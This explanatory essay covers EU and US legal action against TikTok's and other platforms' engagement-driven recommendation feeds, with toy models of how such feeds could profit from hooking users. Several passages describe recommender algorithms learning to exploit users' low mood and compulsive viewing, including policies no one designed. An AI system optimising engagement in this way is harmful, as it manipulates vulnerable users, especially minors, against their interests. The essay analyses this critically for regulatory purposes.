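On 6 November 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's "For You" feed breaches the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms. Among other changes, the Commission wants TikTok to stop using viewing time to decide what to recommend. This would restrict what the algorithm learns from, whereas most platform rules restrict what platforms show and to whom.

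### TikTok's "For You" feed

The Commission's notice, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, describes a feedback loop in which the more a user interacts with a type of video, the more the feed recommends it. The Commission is worried about this loop when the videos are about sadness, isolation and body image, especially when minors and vulnerable adults watch them. According to SCL, a British association for technology lawyers, the Commission believes that repeated exposure to such videos may make people sadder or more anxious, lower their self-esteem and worsen existing eating disorders.

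The Commission therefore alleges both that the feed exploits a user's low mood and that the videos then make it worse. Amnesty International's tests of TikTok support the first claim but can't support the second, because the tests didn't include any sad teenagers.

TikTok already had safeguards, which the Commission considers ineffective. Users can press a button to mark a video "not interested", but SCL reports that the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time. In an invented example, each minute spent on a topic adds 1 point to its score and each press of the button subtracts 2. If a user watches eight sad videos for 30 seconds each and then presses the button once, the topic still gains 2 points overall, so more sad videos follow. The feed can also record viewing time for every video, while users press the button only when they think of it.

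The Commission also found that TikTok's measures to diversify the feed don't reduce the number of similar videos enough. Diversity rules can easily fail this way. For example, a rule against showing two sad videos in a row still allows every second video to be sad.

Engadget's *The EU accuses TikTok's 'rabbit hole' algorithm of breaching its content rules* reports that the Commission wants TikTok to rely more on users' explicit preferences, stop using viewing time as an indicator, make user controls easier to find and use, and test its algorithm regularly. TikTok replied that the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate" and that it gives users direct control over what they see.

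The Commission's findings are not final. TikTok can respond, and the Commission will consult the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators. If the Commission then confirms its findings, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. The case could also end with binding commitments from TikTok, which is how the Commission closed the advertising part of the same investigation in December 2025, according to IT-Online's *European Commission calls out TikTok's 'addictive' algorithm* (2026).

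### Autopilot mode

In February 2026 the European Commission made another preliminary finding against TikTok, about how the app keeps people watching. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) lists infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised recommender as addictive features that can put users into "autopilot mode". The Commission also criticises TikTok for disregarding signs of compulsive use, such as how often people open the app and how long minors spend on it at night. A Commission spokesperson said that 7% of children aged 12 to 15 spend four to five hours a day on TikTok (*Midday press briefing from 06/02/2026*).

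"Autopilot mode" resembles the impulsive system 1 in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, so the model helps assess screen-time breaks, one of the Commission's proposed remedies. In the example with p = 0.9, users watch an average of 9 videos after they have had enough. If an unavoidable break always came within five videos of that point and gave system 2 a chance to leave, the average would fall to at most 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9⁵, or about 3.7.

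Breaks work only if users can't dismiss them on impulse, and the Commission objects that TikTok's existing time-management tools are easy to dismiss. In Allcott and colleagues' experiment, limits that took effect only the next day reduced use.

TikTok called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless". The Commission is also investigating Instagram and Facebook over addiction, partly because of their personalised recommendations (TechCentral.ie, *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content*).

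### Duties under the Digital Services Act

The DSA's strictest duties apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission's February announcement doesn't cite specific articles, but Verfassungsblog's *Just One More Video…* (2026) links the case to three:

- Article 34 requires the largest platforms to assess, every year, the risks that their design creates. These include foreseeable harm to minors and to people's physical and mental well-being.
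- Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks, which can include changing the recommender.
- Article 28 requires platforms that minors can use to keep them safe. The Commission's guidelines on this article, from July 2025, advise turning off autoplay by default and not exposing minors to features aimed mainly at engagement.

Under Articles 34 and 35, the Commission has to show that TikTok assessed a foreseeable risk badly or did too little about it, but it doesn't have to prove that the algorithm learned to change anyone or that a particular user came to harm.

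Two more articles apply directly to recommenders. Article 27 requires platforms to explain their recommenders' main parameters in their terms and conditions, including which criteria matter most and why. Users might learn from this that viewing time matters, but they wouldn't learn whether the system has come to treat susceptible people differently.

Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting their interests. Without it, a feed can't infer that a particular user is sad, but it can still exploit weaknesses most people share, as Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary did in the attention task.

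The option also protects only those who choose it, and it may not undo earlier effects. In an experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, people assigned to switch off X's algorithm kept following the same accounts.

### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act bans some manipulative systems outright. Its definition of AI includes systems that infer recommendations from the data they receive, so it can cover feeds as well as chatbots. Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, contains two relevant bans:

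- An AI system may not use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies if this leads someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.
- An AI system may not exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if this materially distorts behaviour and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

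Both bans cover a system if this is either its objective or its effect. According to the Act's preamble, the provider need not have intended the harm. A company therefore can't defend itself simply by saying that nobody planned the manipulation.

It would still be hard to prove a case against a learned policy. If a designer adds a fake countdown timer to a shop, the technique is in the code. In the clip app, the only evidence of a technique is that some users get more clips than others, and each user can see the clips they get. A regulator would also have to show that people would have decided differently without the technique. The best evidence would be a controlled comparison with another policy, which usually only the company can run. The harm also has to be significant, and a test based on averages could easily miss serious harm to 2% of users.

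The second ban also leaves out many of the hidden states that an algorithm can exploit. It protects children and people in extreme poverty, but not someone who is merely tired, lonely or easily hooked. A policy that targets people by a proxy, such as favourite colour in Williams and colleagues' experiment, could harm many vulnerable people without using age or disability as an input. A regulator would then have to show afterwards that the proxy was connected to the vulnerability.

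### The Los Angeles verdict

In the United States, lawsuits over addictive design have had mixed results. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and Google's YouTube was a substantial factor in harming a 20-year-old woman, who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. It awarded her $3 million in damages and another $3 million in punitive damages, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

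Section 230, a federal law, shields platforms from liability for what other people post, so the woman's lawyers focused on design features such as infinite scroll and autoplay. The companies asked for a new trial, but Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused in June. CNA's *Google and Meta denied new trial in youth social media addiction case* reports that Kuhl found substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed the woman, regardless of its content. Meta and YouTube appealed in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

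The case concerned features that people had deliberately built, so it doesn't settle whether a company is liable when its algorithm learns a harmful policy that nobody designed. Other plaintiffs have been less successful. In November, a California appeals court refused to revive four school districts' negligence and nuisance claims (Curley, 2026, *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*).

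In August, Meta agreed to pay up to about $18 billion to settle claims by nearly every state. The changes it must make to Facebook and Instagram include a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18, according to IBTimes UK's *Google, Meta and TikTok Sue To Block California Law*. Teenagers can also choose a non-algorithmic feed, and parents can make it the default. Part of the payment depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar measures, and neither had joined by early November.

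### State laws on addictive feeds

California and New York have passed laws that restrict personalised feeds for young people:

| Law | Main restriction | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 976 | No personalised feed for minors without a parent's consent | A judge refused to block it; the companies have appealed |
| California, AB 1709 | No personalised feed or autoplay for under-16s | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027; Google, Meta and TikTok have sued |
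| New York, SAFE for Kids Act | No personalised feed or night-time notifications for minors without a parent's consent | Due to take effect on 25 January 2027 |

California told a judge on 3 December that it would not voluntarily delay AB 1709, arguing that the companies had waited too long to sue, according to Atkins's (2026) *Calif. Won't Delay Social Media Law Amid Tech Cos.' Suits*. New York's attorney general can't take legal action over violations until after 24 July 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes Rules For The SAFE For Kids Act*.

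These laws define an addictive feed mainly by the data it uses. Hunton's *New York Attorney General Releases Final Rules for SAFE for Kids Act* gives New York's definition, which covers user-generated posts that a platform selects or ranks using the user's past interactions or other information persistently associated with the user. The definition does not depend on what the algorithm maximises, so it would cover a feed that ranked posts by how much each child would learn from them, but not one that showed every child the same sensational clips.

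Defining feeds this way is practical because a court can check what data a feed uses more easily than whether the feed is harmful. Another California law restricted uses of children's data that could harm their well-being. In March 2026 a federal appeals court found this restriction too vague to enforce, according to CNA's *US appeals court voids much of injunction*.

#### Is a personalised feed free speech?

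The companies argue that the California laws violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In August 2026, federal judge Edward Davila (2026), in *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, rejected this argument at an early stage of the SB 976 case, finding the companies had not shown they were likely to win. Stanciuc (2026), in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*, reports that Davila called a personalised feed "merely a mirror" of users' perceived interests. A platform recommends cat videos because an algorithm predicts that the user will watch them, not because its managers think cats are good.

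Davila also refused to block the law during the appeal, as MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026) reports. In October the two sides were still filing their arguments.

A mirror is a good comparison for a system that only infers what people like, but it fits less well if the system also changes what they like. California itself argues in the appeal that personalised feeds are "habit-forming", according to MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026). Such an effect wouldn't necessarily weaken the ruling, because a feed can change people without expressing an opinion.

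Appeals courts may have more trouble with the connection to Section 230. Mondaq's *The Pipe, Not The Posts* argues that Section 230 should protect a feed that only passes on other people's posts, and that the First Amendment should protect one that adds something of the company's own. Judge Kuhl found that Section 230 doesn't cover design choices, and Judge Davila found that personalisation probably isn't protected speech. They considered different features, but if both approaches survive appeal, companies could lose both defences for the same algorithm.

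### Would dropping viewing time help?

Viewing time captures reactions that people don't choose to give. Someone may pause on an upsetting video without wanting another, but the feed still counts the pause as interest. In Amnesty's automated tests, viewing time was TikTok's main way to infer an interest in sadness. Without that signal, TikTok would have had little basis for showing those accounts more sad videos.

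Whether the incentive to hook people disappears depends on the signals that remain. Take the clip app with γ = 0.9, but suppose it now maximises likes. Calm users like 10% of articles and 8% of clips, and each clip still hooks a calm user with probability 0.2. Showing a clip therefore loses 0.02 likes today. If hooked users like a share x of clips, then with probability 0.2 the clip adds x − 0.10 likes to every later visit. The app gains if

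0.2 × (x − 0.10) × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) > 0.02

which requires x to be more than about 11%. So if hooked users like clips even slightly more often than calm users like articles, the app still gains by hooking people. If hooked users scroll passively and like only 5% of what they see, the incentive disappears. TikTok could find out which is closer to the truth by checking how often its most compulsive users press "like".

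The new signals could also favor content that is harmful in different ways. A feed that depends on likes, comments and shares may show fewer sad videos but more videos that make people angry enough to reply.

Even if TikTok removed viewing time from its recommender, staff could still use viewing time to choose between versions of the recommender. As with Krueger and colleagues' populations of learners, this selection could favour a version that hooks people. To prevent this, a regulator would also have to restrict the measures staff use to decide which version to release.

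Dropping viewing time as a signal also has a drawback for users. Many people rarely press a button, so the feed would have less data about them and would rely mostly on data from those who do. Explicit preferences can fill part of the gap, although being hooked may change what people say they want. TikTok would therefore need to measure mood and compulsive use directly in the regular tests that the Commission wants.
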